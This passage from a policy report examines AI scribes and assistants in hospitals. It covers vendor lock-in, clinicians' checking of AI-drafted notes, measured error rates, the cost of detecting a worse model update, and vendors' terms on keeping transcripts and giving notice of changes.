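| Cost of leaving | Up to $1 billion or more for a large system | Small for a single tool, larger if the hospital has built its own agents |
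| Replacing the core | A new vendor and new data formats | A new model behind the same screen |
| Choice of supplier | Three vendors run about 80% of hospitals | Several scribe companies, AI developers and the hospital's own staff |

The most useful difference is that hospitals can test AI tools before using them widely. The hospital in Yuksel's study piloted its assistant before opening it to everyone, and Memorial could hold back 50 features. This helps only if hospitals use the option, and Inspira began with more than 50 tools on the first day.

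Sometimes only the record vendor can replace an AI model. Epic has worked with Microsoft to bring OpenAI's models into the record, and Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic* also covers how Epic deploys AI. Epic can therefore change the model behind a feature, but a hospital can do so only if it runs its own assistant, as Yuksel's did. Hospitals that can change models may still not do so. In the sepsis case, hospitals often did not adopt a better model even though they only needed to train it.

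Rival scribes are the least durable of these protections. They exist because they reached hospitals before Epic's product did, and hospitals are now deciding which scribe to keep. If most choose Epic's, a hospital that wants to leave it in 2030 may find few other vendors to switch to, as happened with record systems.

### Could assistants loosen the vendor's hold?

Some people in the industry expect the opposite of lock-in. Kienan O'Brien, a director at Redesign Health, told Fierce Healthcare that Epic could come to look like a pure "system of record", a store of data that other companies' agents read and update (*The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say*, 2026). The argument is that an agent that handles an insurance appeal or schedules a scan has to work across several organisations' software, and Epic has no special advantage outside its own software.

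An AI assistant that could connect to any vendor's record might weaken lock-in, because much of the cost of changing records is retraining. Clinicians who ask an assistant for the latest potassium result do not need to know which tab it is on, so a new record would disrupt them less if they worked mainly through the assistant. Michael Hasselberg, a senior executive at Nebraska Medicine, told Axios that building AI tools has never been easier for health systems with their own data scientists. Small hospitals usually have none, so this option is open mainly to the systems that already have the most bargaining power.

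O'Brien himself thinks Epic has countered the threat well so far by releasing features faster and expanding into staff scheduling and other business software. Epic also decides what an outside agent can do in its record. OpenAI's plugin retrieves information from the chart, while Epic's own scribe also queues orders. An outside assistant limited to retrieval could replace the search box and the summary, but the clinician would still have to sign the note and place the order on Epic's screens, which account for most of the retraining cost.

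## Whether clinicians check what the assistant writes

A clinician has to sign what an assistant produces, whichever company supplies it, so the safety of a scribe's note, a drafted reply or a queued order depends on one person reading it and noticing errors. Researchers call the effort this takes the verification burden. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Vendors and hospitals design the review step, and their choices can reduce or worsen both problems.

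### What the clinician sees before signing

One design choice is whether each statement in the draft note links to its source. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes a scribe from Abridge that put its draft in a secure web portal, where clinicians could highlight a passage to read the transcript behind it or hear the recording. If the draft says that a patient has stopped taking ibuprofen, her doctor can check in a few seconds.

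The links do not last, because the system erased recordings and transcripts after a short grace period. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports that the period was 30 days at Hawaii Pacific Health, which used the same vendor. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but a doctor who doubts the note six months later has no recording or transcript to check it against. Links also do little to help doctors find omissions, since the note has no text to highlight where a sentence is missing.

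A scribe could also mark its least certain statements, such as a drug name that was unclear in the recording. Olson and colleagues don't mention such marks, and they might not work as intended. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. Marking one sentence as doubtful might likewise lead a hurried reader to assume that all the others are correct.

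Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, describe a Microsoft scribe inside Epic at Stanford's emergency department. Within minutes of the end of a recording, it filled four sections that doctors could build into their note templates. Another ready-made section stated that the clinician had reviewed the text. If a doctor did nothing further, the draft stayed in the note. Because the review statement came from a template, it is weak evidence that anyone read the draft.

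A hospital could instead require doctors to confirm certain items one by one before signing, such as new diagnoses, drugs or doses. Doctors may start confirming items out of habit, as happened with alerts, so the list would have to be short. The trials below compared having a scribe with not having one, and none set out to compare review designs.

### What scribes do to workload

The first randomised trial came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to two months with Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe, or their usual way of working. Time spent on notes fell 9.5% more with Nabla's scribe than in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With Microsoft's scribe the difference was 1.7%, which could have been chance.

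The savings were small in absolute terms. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users cut an average of 41 seconds from each note, while the control group cut 18. But physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the average understates the saving in the visits where they did. Relative to the control group, task load fell by 39.9 points with Microsoft's scribe and 31.7 with Nabla, on the same 0 to 400 scale Melnick's team used. The Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance.

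The University of Wisconsin ran a smaller and longer trial of Abridge's scribe, which its investigators describe in slides from January 2026 (Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The trial randomly assigned 66 practitioners, all willing to use the tool, to three groups that started at different times over 24 weeks, so that those who had started could be compared with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that exhaustion and detachment from work fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, too little to count as an improvement under the trial's rules.

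Wisconsin's practitioners also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. Their work outside normal hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but when the investigators removed the most extreme 3% of observations, that reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

The most widely quoted result is larger and less reliable. Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians at six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no control group, and of its 451 participants, 272 completed both surveys and 186 of those supplied the burnout figures. The vendor distributed the surveys at five of the six systems, and the answers were not anonymous. National burnout rates were falling at the time, but only by about five points a year, too slowly to explain a 13-point drop in a month. Some of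 the drop could be due to volunteers' enthusiasm for a new tool and to the loss of participants who disliked it.

Hawaii Pacific Health found a smaller change, with burnout falling from 47 to 40 of its 79 clinicians, which was not statistically significant. Harvey and colleagues also compared the time clinicians thought they had saved with what the software logged. Before the pilot, 25 clinicians reported at least eight hours a week of record work outside clinic hours, and afterwards only 6 did. Yet Epic's logs showed that the heaviest users of the scribe saved about 14 minutes a day on notes overall and less than four minutes a day outside working hours, and the latter change could have been chance. The survey covered everyone and the logs covered only the heavy users, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference.

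Physicians may feel less burdened because they no longer have to listen and write notes at the same time. In Olson and colleagues' surveys, clinicians' ratings of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10. RheumNow describes a study that compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions and found modest time savings. In the same article, Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham said the savings were unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout.

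In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (August 2026), Gong, Bang and Lee pooled three studies and found that scribes roughly halved the odds of burnout (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). The prediction interval, the range in which the effect at a new hospital would probably fall, was 0.06 to 3.82. If 45% of a hospital's physicians have burnout, an odds ratio of 0.47 would lower the rate to about 28%, and the ends of the prediction interval would put it at about 5% and 76%.

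The interval is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The width is due more to limited evidence than to disagreement, since the three studies gave similar results. All three compared the same clinicians before and after they started using a scribe, and one adjusted for existing trends. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the burnout result as low and the certainty of the reduction in mental workload as moderate. It is reasonable to conclude that scribes make note-writing feel easier for people who choose to use them, but how much they reduce burnout in a whole workforce is unknown.

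### From writing to checking

Clinicians who use an AI scribe spend some of the typing time they save on reading. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto treating actors and timed what they did. Typing took up 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe, and documentation took up 11.2% with one, which the abstract reports as a 69.1% reduction.

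That figure counts typing, handwriting and pasting, but not reading the draft. The average time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds. Its share of the encounter rose from 16.2% to 23.2% (P = .06), and the total length of the encounter did not change significantly. Nine physicians are too few to be sure, and the scribes did not connect to the record software, which added some work. But the extra time is probably a good sign, because a physician who finished faster might have read less.

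Whether an AI scribe reduces work also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a pilot in one emergency department comparing Abridge's scribe with human scribes. Physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Perhaps they trusted the human scribes more, or those scribes had already checked the notes.

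AI-drafted replies to patients have saved less time than AI-drafted notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies and finds that in real clinics few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all the drafts needed edits, and time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations, which suggests that correcting a draft may take longer than writing a reply.

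AI that gives a second opinion can add work. Gong and colleagues review a German study in which radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI and 15.7 without. In an American study from the same review, a sepsis alert for children raised staff's workload scores from 43 to 57. None of the review's 21 studies measured verification burden or automation bias with a validated instrument. The literature can therefore show that clinicians feel relieved, but not whether this is because the scribe does the work or because they have stopped checking what it writes.

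### What the drafts get wrong

The most useful count of errors comes from a summer 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In the pilot, 31 physicians rated drafts of notes from their own visits, usually on the same day. Of 356 drafts, 64 (18%) left out something the physician would have included, 41 (11.5%) contained something nobody had said, and 33 (9.3%) misreported or misattributed something that had come up. About two thirds had no faults.

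The physicians judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. A third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Each note is fluent and medically plausible, so a later reader would have no reason to doubt it.

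The count is probably too low, since physicians could report only the errors they noticed, and they relied on memory rather than the recording. Scribes have also improved since 2024. But the Hawaiian pilot the following winter had similar results, with 23 of 494 notes (4.7%) receiving one of the two lowest ratings for accuracy. In the UCLA trial, physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products, all of which omitted content.

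Error rates look much smaller when counted per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an analysis of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models, in which 1.47% of sentences were invented and the omission rate was 3.45%. Reviewers judged 44% of the inventions significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one invention, if inventions occurred independently. A buyer told that a scribe is 98.5% accurate should ask whether the figure counts sentences or whole notes.

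### How often clinicians catch the errors

Ordinary use reveals little about missed errors because they go unrecorded, so researchers have to plant errors or keep every version of a note. In an experiment published in 2025, Biro and other researchers gave 20 primary care physicians drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulated record. Some of the drafts contained deliberate errors, and the physicians sent 35% to 45% of those drafts unchanged. The share of errors they missed must have been at least that high, since an edited reply can still contain the error.

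The experiment was small, and a physician may take less care with an invented patient. Editing is a poor guide to checking, so the real pilots are weak evidence against its result, even though clinicians in them edited nearly every draft they used. At Davis, the ear, nose and throat surgeons found no fault in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the notes for which the vendor supplied figures, presumably to suit their own style. A physician could also correct a tenfold overdose by deleting one zero, which would barely register as an edit.

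About 15% of the Davis notes for which the vendor supplied figures went into the record with no edits, as did 21% of the rated notes in Hawaii. Some of these drafts will have been correct. Physicians at Davis all used the same tool, but the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The best evidence on language models and diagnosis is a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Researchers gave 44 physicians six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those whose suggestions contained errors did significantly worse. All participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that kind does not remove the problem. The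 trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

Older experiments suggest how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were categories, not prose, and the paper found no study that had tested whether fluent text makes people more trusting.

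*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check independently. If that holds for clinical assistants, a summary of ten years of records is riskier than a visit note, because the doctor attended the visit but has not read the records.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, is more reassuring. It tested whether physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient copied it into their notes. A classifier could not tell their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and the two groups did not differ significantly in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that physicians keep their own judgement when they examine the patient themselves. But the trial tested for a general shift in the notes, so it would not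 have detected an occasional uncaught error.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne, shows how hospitals could measure the errors doctors miss without planting any in the drafts. The researchers kept the transcript of each visit, the uncorrected draft and the final note. Comparing the transcript with the draft shows the scribe's errors, and checking the final note shows which ones the doctor fixed. A hospital that deletes its transcripts after 30 days would have to make the comparison before then.

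### Notes, error rate, share missed

The number of errors that reach patients' charts is the product of three quantities:

uncaught errors = notes × error rate × share missed.

The Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes. If 5.3% of them contained a potentially serious error, about 400 drafts did. The share that physicians missed is unknown, so the table uses 10%, 20% and 40%. The first two are invented, and the third is close to the share of faulty replies that went out unedited in Biro's experiment. The table is also based on the assumption that a better model halves the error rate.

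| 7,545 notes | Drafts with a serious error | Share missed | Errors reaching the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Better model, same checking | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Better model, less checking | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Better model, checking as in Biro's experiment | 200 | 40% | 80 |

In the third row, the better model makes no difference to patients. In the fourth, twice as many errors reach them as before. If a new model cuts the error rate by some factor, patients benefit only if the share of errors that clinicians miss rises by less than that factor.

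No study has shown that clinicians check less as scribes improve, but there are reasons to expect it. A doctor who finds a serious error in one draft out of 20 sees one on most working days. If the rate were one in 500, she might go a month without seeing any, and reading every line would seem like wasted effort, as it would be for nearly every note. Doctors could come to accept drafts out of habit, much as they came to dismiss alerts.

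If the model becomes accurate enough, fewer errors will reach the charts even if nobody checks its notes. At Davis, 400 serious errors would have reached the charts if nobody had caught any. With a model that had one hundredth of the error rate, the number would have been 4. Notes that physicians write themselves also contain errors and omissions, which none of these studies counted in a comparable way. The fair comparison is between the errors that remain after review and the errors in the notes physicians would otherwise have written.

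Use of the scribe at Wisconsin has grown from 66 trial participants to 556 users, who have produced 208,447 notes with it. At that volume, one more serious error per thousand signed notes would put about 200 more serious errors in patients' charts.

### Faster notes and fuller schedules

Clinicians need time to check a scribe's notes, and the hospital controls how much time they have. The risk is that managers will fill the time a scribe saves with more patients. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) quotes the view that a scribe should pay for itself if a physician can see one or two extra patients a month. That is too few to keep physicians from checking their notes, but it makes extra visits the way to justify the cost.

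At 20 visits a day, the UCLA result comes to a saving of about 8 minutes. Hawaii's heavy users saved about 14 minutes a day and Wisconsin's practitioners about 22. These savings leave room for at most one more appointment a day. Some clinicians reported in surveys that they saved hours a week, and a manager who relied on those reports might add several appointments. The time for the extra visits would then have to come from something else, and reading the assistant's drafts is easy to shorten because nobody sees it happen.

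There is little evidence so far that this has begun. After a month with a scribe, clinicians in Olson and colleagues' study agreed somewhat more that they could add an urgent patient to a session, with the average rating rising from 6.2 to 6.7 out of 10. But their estimate of how many they could add stayed at about 2.2. In Stanford's emergency department, scribes saved 72.6 seconds of documentation per patient during the shift and added 9.1 seconds after it. The added time may be checking that doctors postponed, though the increase is tiny. None of these studies tracked the share of errors missed as schedules changed.

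Wisconsin has cut the number of practitioners using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. It has also cut its budget by $2 million, which those savings are meant to cover. The savings came from replacing human scribes, not from adding visits, so they put no direct pressure on the time clinicians have for review. However, returning to human scribes would now require new money.

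### How hard the review step will be to change

The answers to the four questions from the history of records are mixed here. A patient whose chart wrongly lists diabetes may have trouble with treatment or insurance for years, and the physician who signed the note is responsible for the error. The hospital's purchasing committee, which chooses the software, is not directly affected by either problem. Clinicians' objections might reach it sooner than they did with electronic records, though, because individual doctors can decline to use an AI scribe.

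Before buying an assistant, a committee can see whether a draft links to its source, how long the recording is kept and whether text enters the note by default. It can also plant errors in a trial, as Biro's team did, and count how many its own physicians catch. But it can't learn from a short pilot how carefully they will read drafts in the third year. The UCLA trial lasted two months and Wisconsin's lasted 24 weeks, and participants in both knew from the start that researchers were studying them.

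After installation, users' habits are harder to change than the settings. A hospital can rewrite its templates and the sentence that attests to review, while links and marks of uncertainty depend mainly on the vendor. Users would see any added step as lost time. In interviews, nearly all of the ten Wisconsin participants said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away. This attachment gives a hospital good reason to keep the tool, but makes it awkward to add steps that slow it down.

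Budgets at Wisconsin already depend on clinicians signing notes quickly, and schedules may come to as well. Billing staff work from the signed note, and so does any assistant that later summarises the chart, which will repeat a wrong diagnosis to every doctor who asks. Most of these dependencies result from the hospital's own decisions, unlike the links between a record and the hospital's other systems. A hospital that sets aside time for review before it fills the schedule can keep that time by giving up a few visits a week. If it tries to recover the time later, it will have to cancel appointments already included in its budget.

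## Whether hospitals can measure errors and control updates

Even careful clinicians will miss some of an assistant's errors, so a hospital needs to know how many get through and whether an update has made matters worse. It can compare notes with transcripts, as in the Melbourne study, before and after the update. To do this, it needs the saved recordings and drafts, a log of what the model received and wrote, and notice from the vendor when the model changes. It also needs permission for someone other than the signing clinician to review these records, and a way to restore the old version if the new one is worse.

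### How many hospitals test their models

The best figures cover predictive models such as sepsis alerts, not scribes. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and other researchers analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals for the journal *Health Affairs*. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, meaning errors that affect some groups of patients more than others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

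The 2024 figures in Chang and colleagues' federal brief are much higher, at 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring after installation, but they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. The shares that checked all or most of their models were 71%, 57% and 58%. On that stricter count, the brief's 2023 figures are 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, almost the same as Nong's. The improvement in a year was therefore about 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. Comparing the headline figures would overstate these gains as 21 and 30 points.

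Hospitals reported all of this about themselves, and 15% did not know whether they had tested for accuracy. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, by Angus, Khera and colleagues, quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, as saying he does not believe that any US health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The hospitals' reports and Califf's remark can both be right, because a hospital can check a model once against last year's patients and still lack the sample size, staff and money to show that it works on the wards.

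Nong's team also found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, probably because building and testing need the same skills. Hospitals that buy models from their record vendor, as most do, have less of that expertise.

### What Epic's tools can check

Epic has made some of this testing easier. In April 2024 it announced software that collects and maps the data needed to evaluate a model, which Epic's Seth Hain called the most time-consuming part of the work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. In May it released Seismometer, an open-source tool with a dashboard that users can filter to see how well a model works for different groups of patients, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). Michigan Medicine later used Seismometer to validate its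 sepsis model, according to This Week Health's *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* (2025). Because the code is public, a hospital that dislikes getting the model and the test from the same company can at least check the calculations.

This approach suits predictions because the chart eventually shows whether the patient developed sepsis. A note has no later outcome to check it against. If a scribe wrongly records diabetes, the chart lists diabetes, and the best evidence of the mistake is the conversation. The 2024 version of the tool did not validate generative models. Epic now publishes a package called evaluation-instruments, but software can compare a note with the conversation only if someone kept a record of it.

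### The Brussels hospital

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, which runs its own assistant inside Epic, has much more control than most hospitals. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that the hospital bought a server for $400,000, which it also uses for research and for coding diagnoses. They estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model for similar tasks on hardware costing less than $50,000.

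When a clinician asks a question, the software sends the model the patient's basic data and up to 20 documents from the record. The answer comes with a list of the documents the system consulted. Clinicians can rate the answer, pick a reason and add a comment.

Before the hospital changes the model, its staff test the new one on medical examination questions and a set of internal tasks. Physicians from several specialties then use it in real care for a fixed period. The hospital releases the model to everyone or rejects it, depending on what they report. A versioning system links each response to the model that produced it. The hospital also notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant is a medical device made for in-house use, which commits the hospital to safety and quality requirements.

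The pilot included 28 physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen used the assistant daily, and five tried it and then stopped. The physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 favourably and 22 unfavourably.

One physician commented that the assistant seemed unable to see pathology reports. The hospital's software had not indexed the pathology results correctly, so the model never received them, and a better model would not have fixed the problem. Without a record of what the model received, the hospital might have blamed the model. Another physician reported that the assistant had invented a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, but added that the statement was true and not yet in the notes. A third gave a favourable rating while complaining that the assistant had inaccurately transcribed measurements from an eye operation, so a count of ratings alone would have recorded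 that answer as a success.

After the hospital opened the assistant to all staff, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it from 8 May to 13 October 2025. They rated fewer than 1% of its answers, 90 favourably and 100 unfavourably, which is little more than one rating a day. Griot and colleagues think users rated a larger share of answers in the pilot because they were volunteers who knew that researchers were watching.

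By a rough calculation, voluntary ratings would reveal little about a faulty update. Staff sent about 20,000 messages in those five months. If 1% of the answers contained a serious error and an update doubled that rate, there would be about 200 more faulty answers. If users rated these no more often than other answers, the hospital would receive about two more complaints.

Griot and colleagues suggest reading a systematic sample of conversations or using a second model to flag suspicious answers. Privacy complicates both methods. When they classified how staff used the assistant in the pilot, they analysed only the first message and title of each conversation to protect patients' anonymity. The study did not measure error rates. Saint-Luc can choose which version it runs, but nobody has shown that it can tell which version is safer.

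### The cost of noticing a doubled error rate

Suppose that 1% of a hospital's signed notes contain a serious error and an update raises the share to 2%. The hospital reviews a random sample of notes from before the update and another from after it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of notes in each sample is

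*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates before and after, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 notes before and 2,300 after.

The table also gives costs, which assume that a reviewer takes ten minutes to compare a note with its transcript and is paid $150 an hour. Both figures are invented. The top row starts from 5.3%, the share of drafts at Davis that physicians judged potentially harmful.

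| Error rate before and after | Notes in each sample | Reviewers' time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% and 10.6% | 400 | 130 hours | $20,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 770 hours | $115,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 7,800 hours | $1.2 million |

Checking a model therefore gets more expensive as the model improves. A hospital can halve the cost by using each review as the baseline for the next. The estimate covers one product and one overall error rate, and detecting a fault that affects only cardiology notes would require a separate sample.

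Published evaluations are far smaller. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared only 18 pairs of notes, because its researchers had little time to collect data before the trial began. The AI notes scored slightly higher overall and slightly lower on accuracy. The sample was too small to measure rare errors. If 1% of notes contained a serious error, a sample of 18 would include none 83% of the time, and if 2% did, 70% of the time.

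A cheaper method is to have a second model compare every note with its transcript and pass the doubtful ones to a reviewer, although the hospital would still have to read a sample of the unflagged notes to learn what the second model misses. Another is to replay a fixed set of test consultations after each update, which requires no patient data. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes how Sebastian Fox and other researchers ran 142 consultations, many of them mock ones, through three commercial scribes. In one scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the note recorded the splint as applied. Replays like this can expose frequent faults, but at an error rate of 1%, 142 consultations would produce only one or two errors.

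Hospitals could also share the work. Ten hospitals on the same version of the same scribe would each need to read only 230 notes before the update and 230 after, at a cost of about $11,500 per hospital. Someone would have to coordinate them. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reported that the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, was planning a network of "assurance labs" to validate AI systems and monitor them in use. Such a lab could run a pooled review if the hospitals still had the transcripts and their contracts let outsiders read them.

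### What vendors keep and who may look

Vendors' public documents show no common practice for retaining data. CarePilot, a small vendor, either does not store audio or deletes it within 24 hours. Under Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*, the company keeps everything until the customer sets a limit, which can be as short as one day. SimplePractice, which sells software to therapists, deletes audio as soon as it has a transcript. Since June 2026 it has kept a de-identified transcript if the customer agrees, but without the draft or the signed note, so nobody could use it to count errors in either.

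Microsoft keeps the audio and transcripts from its scribe, Dragon Copilot, for up to 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*. The hospital's own quality team may have no way to see them. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* explains that nurses cannot play recordings back, and that a transcript can be read only by the nurse who made the recording and only during the current shift. The view that links each value to its source disappears once the nurse files the values. Nurse managers cannot review the original transcripts either, according to Nuance's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)*. These rules apply to the nurses' version, and settings vary between hospitals.

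In a December 2025 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Goodman and Morgan believe that most US hospitals, and perhaps all, delete transcripts after the clinician finalises the note (summarised in IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?*, 2025). Hospitals have not published their policies, so this evidence is informal and comes from conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks. Some AI companies, meanwhile, keep de-identified recordings and transcripts to build future products.

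### The case for deleting

Hospitals delete transcripts mainly because they fear malpractice suits. During discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, a patient's lawyer could obtain the transcript and look for differences from the signed note. Some differences would be harmless, since a good note leaves things out. But a transcript can also help a clinician by showing that she explained the risks of an operation.

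The privacy argument for deleting recordings is stronger. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that a recording captures whatever the patient says about relatives and friends, who have not agreed to it. Stolen verbatim conversations would also do more damage than stolen notes. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, NHS Scotland's guidance says that data from clinical sessions should be deleted automatically unless the law or operations require otherwise.

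Hospitals must also decide who can access the records an AI assistant creates, how long to keep them and when to disclose them. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) warns that these questions arise separately for the audio, transcript, summary, draft and system logs that one visit can produce. If these count as part of the medical record, state law may set how long the hospital must keep them. A judge in Washington State has ruled that exam-room audio is administrative, like handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to it, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling was one of the first of its kind and concerned patients' access, so it may not protect recordings in a malpractice case.

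Transcripts and audio would need little disk space. A 20-minute conversation is about 3,000 words, so transcripts for all 208,447 notes that Wisconsin's users have produced would take up about 4 gigabytes, and compressed audio about a terabyte. Securing the files and answering requests for them would cost much more than storing them.

These objections are persuasive against keeping everything indefinitely, but much weaker against keeping a small sample briefly. A sample of 2,300 is about 1% of Wisconsin's notes. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping audio for a short, restricted period, sampling at random with weighting by clinical risk, and using reviewers who are independent of the clinicians' managers. It also proposes separating these reviews from any disciplinary process, because clinicians who fear surveillance might start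 speaking for the recording instead of the patient. Goodman and Morgan add that US law may already shield transcripts from discovery if hospitals use them strictly to improve quality.

### Notice of changes, and the way back

A hospital can use stored transcripts to compare error rates before and after a model update only if it learns of the update before the old transcripts are deleted. If a vendor deletes transcripts after 30 days and changes its model on 1 March, a hospital that finds out in mid-April can no longer measure the old error rate, because the transcripts from before the change are gone.

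Microsoft's general FAQ explains how the company tells customers about security problems, but not whether or how it tells them about changes to the model. Microsoft may promise such notice in individual contracts, which hospitals and vendors seldom publish.

Saint-Luc can return to an earlier model because it holds its own copy. A hospital that uses a vendor's hosted model can go back only while the vendor still runs the old one. Vendors have reasonable grounds to move everyone at once, since maintaining several versions is expensive and a safety fix should reach all patients quickly. Staying on an old model can also do harm, as it did when hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after a better one was available.

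A time limit would deal with most of this. A large hospital could collect 2,300 notes in days, and five reviewers could read them in about two weeks. If hospitals got a month's notice and could keep using the old version for a month or two after the update, they would have enough time to compare the versions and go back if necessary.

### Which terms will be hard to get later

The four questions from the history of records give different answers for each of these properties.

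| Property | Harm falls on someone other than the buyer | Hard to see before purchase | Hard to change later | Other things come to depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings and drafts | Yes | No | Easy for future visits, impossible for deleted ones | Promises to patients |
| Logs of what the model received and wrote | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the vendor runs the model | Little |
| Notice of model changes | Yes | No | At contract renewal | Little |
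| Access to an earlier version | Yes | No | Yes, if the vendor runs the model | Templates and agents built around one model |
| Access for outside monitors | Yes | No | At contract renewal | Little |

A hospital's lawyers can read most of these terms in the contract before purchase. They could also read hold-harmless clauses, which lasted anyway, so who wants a term to change matters more than whether it is visible. Transcript deletion is the hardest term to change because the hospital benefits from it. The committees that set retention policy are there to protect the hospital from lawsuits, but a patient with a wrong diagnosis in the chart would be better off if the transcript survived. A hospital also commits itself to deletion by telling patients about it. The Royal Devon hospitals in England tell patients that the system deletes their information automatically once the documentation is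 complete, and a hospital that has said this would need to inform patients again before it kept even a sample.

Notice of model changes should be the easiest term for hospitals to win because, like the ban on gag clauses, it costs vendors little. Vendors are more likely to resist keeping old versions running, which costs them money for every customer that asks. A hospital still choosing between several scribe companies can make both terms a condition of purchase. A hospital that has already bought its record vendor's whole suite has to wait until the contract is up for renewal, and by then it may have no other scribe it could threaten to switch to.

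## Whose interests the assistant's settings serve

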